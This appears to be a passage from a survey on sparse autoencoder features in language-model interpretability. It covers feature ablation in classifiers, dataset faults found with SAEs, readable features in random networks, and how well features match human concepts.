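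Features may also matter more in a fine-tuned classifier. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the word that most influenced the prediction for each text and removed the directions of the SAE features active on that word. In RoBERTa models fine-tuned for each task, this reduced a probe's accuracy by 75% on film reviews and 82% on news, but not at all on toxic comments. In LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which they had not fine-tuned, accuracy never fell by more than 1.9%.

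Fine-tuning is only one of the differences between these models, so it may not be the cause. The edit was also crude. On the news data, the probe's accuracy fell to about 13%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels, so the edit must have pushed many stories towards a wrong label instead of merely erasing information. Garg and colleagues' own unsupervised method, which assigns each word to one of a fixed set of vectors, reduced accuracy in Qwen2.5 by 15% to 30%. Unsupervised concepts can therefore affect a probe's decisions in these larger models even where SAE features hardly do.

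### Finding concepts nobody has listed

Detection and steering both start with a concept that someone has already named. Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that such tasks are the wrong use for SAEs. They say that the negative results concern tasks where the concepts are inputs, whereas SAEs are especially good at tasks where the concepts are outputs. For example, a health researcher might not know which properties of a patient's notes predict an outcome, and so could not collect labels for them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods require the concepts to be known in advance, and suggest that supervised methods and SAEs can complement each other.

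Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of this kind. The first involved a dataset meant to test whether a classifier could tell human writing from ChatGPT's. An SAE feature that responded mainly to full stops had an AUC of 0.82, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes.

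The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels were ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the feature did considerably better than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. Since the two were about equally accurate overall, the feature must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labeled sentences.

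Kantamneni and colleagues later found both faults using ordinary logistic regression too, and count this against SAEs. However, they had already found them with the SAE, so they knew what to look for. A fairer test would give the same unfamiliar datasets to two groups of people, one with each tool, and count the faults each group found. The researchers do see one advantage for SAEs here, because a probe gives a single direction for the whole task, while an SAE divides it into several features that a person can inspect separately.

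Girrbach and Akata had no label to predict when they applied their SAE topics to 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints and followed the topics over time. Domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and declined afterwards, while landscapes and buildings became much more common in the twentieth century. The SAE's input was captions written by an AI model, so a historian would want to check some of the prints before relying on these trends.

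### Readable features in random networks

Whether a feature reflects the texts or the network may not matter to someone studying the texts, but it matters a great deal to someone studying what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested which of the two SAE features reflect by training SAEs on untrained networks.

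They compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions whose weights were random, including some with random word embeddings. For each SAE, they took 100 features and had a language model write a description of each from the text that activated it. They then gave the language model text with certain words marked, and it had to judge from the description alone whether those words activated the feature.

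In many cases, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test wasn't simply too easy.

If a random network always receives the same vector for *coffee*, its activations on *coffee* will have something in common, and an SAE can find it. A description such as "the word coffee" will then predict very well when the feature activates, although the network has learned nothing about coffee. The features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few different word pieces at every layer. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular words in the later layers.

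Bolukbasi and colleagues had already used random directions in BERT to show that readable top sentences are weak evidence of a learned concept. Here, even descriptions that predicted activations on other text were not enough evidence. A feature that responds to *coffee*, *espresso* and *a hot drink* but not to *coffee table* would be better evidence of learning than one that responds to every use of the word *coffee*. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract features are.

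### How closely do features match human concepts?

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of all inputs it applies to, and an SAE feature as the set of all inputs that activate it. The feature matches the concept if the two sets are the same.

They applied this standard to a concept with a clear definition, the first letter of a word. For each letter in each of 36 SAEs trained on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they found the most selective feature among those active on at least 70% of the word pieces beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter, and most were too broad. The feature for *b*, for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to mean something closer to "a *b* near the start".

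In the standard type of SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, just as a linear probe or a supervised dimension is. A single feature can therefore separate a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can put all of the concept's examples on one side and everything else on the other. Four-star reviews may be difficult to separate because they could lie between three-star and five-star ones. Labels help in choosing the best boundary, but no single flat boundary can isolate a group that has other groups on every side.

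Several features together can identify a concept better than one. Zhang and colleagues counted an input as belonging to a concept only if every feature in a chosen group was active. In artificial data, a concept surrounded by others had an F1 score of 0.405 with one feature and 0.887 with seven. They also tested ten kinds of image and Yelp reviews at each of the five star ratings. With standard SAEs, 13 of these 15 concepts scored highest with more than one feature, although the gain was sometimes small. For one-star reviews, the score rose only from 0.541 with one feature to 0.590 with three.

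In SAEs that keep only the k highest activations, whether one feature is active depends on how strongly the others respond, so features can have more complicated boundaries. For 12 of the 15 concepts, the best score across both types of SAE came from a single feature of this kind. A feature may therefore look simple because it works alone, even though what it represents depends partly on the features it competes with.

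Features that match human concepts poorly can still be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which a specific feature covered most of what activated a narrower one, and 70% of these pairs formed a sensible hierarchy, such as *Reuters* and *CNN* under news media. Some combinations also produced recognisable concepts that neither feature had alone. For example, one feature responded to forms of *add* and another to verbs about sorting, and the inputs that activated both were largely words like *add*, *insert* and *delete*. Other combinations meant nothing, even when the two features were active together far more often than expected by chance.

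The letter experiment also shows how easily a test can miss a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues found a rule to describe the feature for *b*. The rule's F1 score was 0.93 on held-out word pieces but fell to 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out test of the 2020 supervised dimensions has the same weakness.
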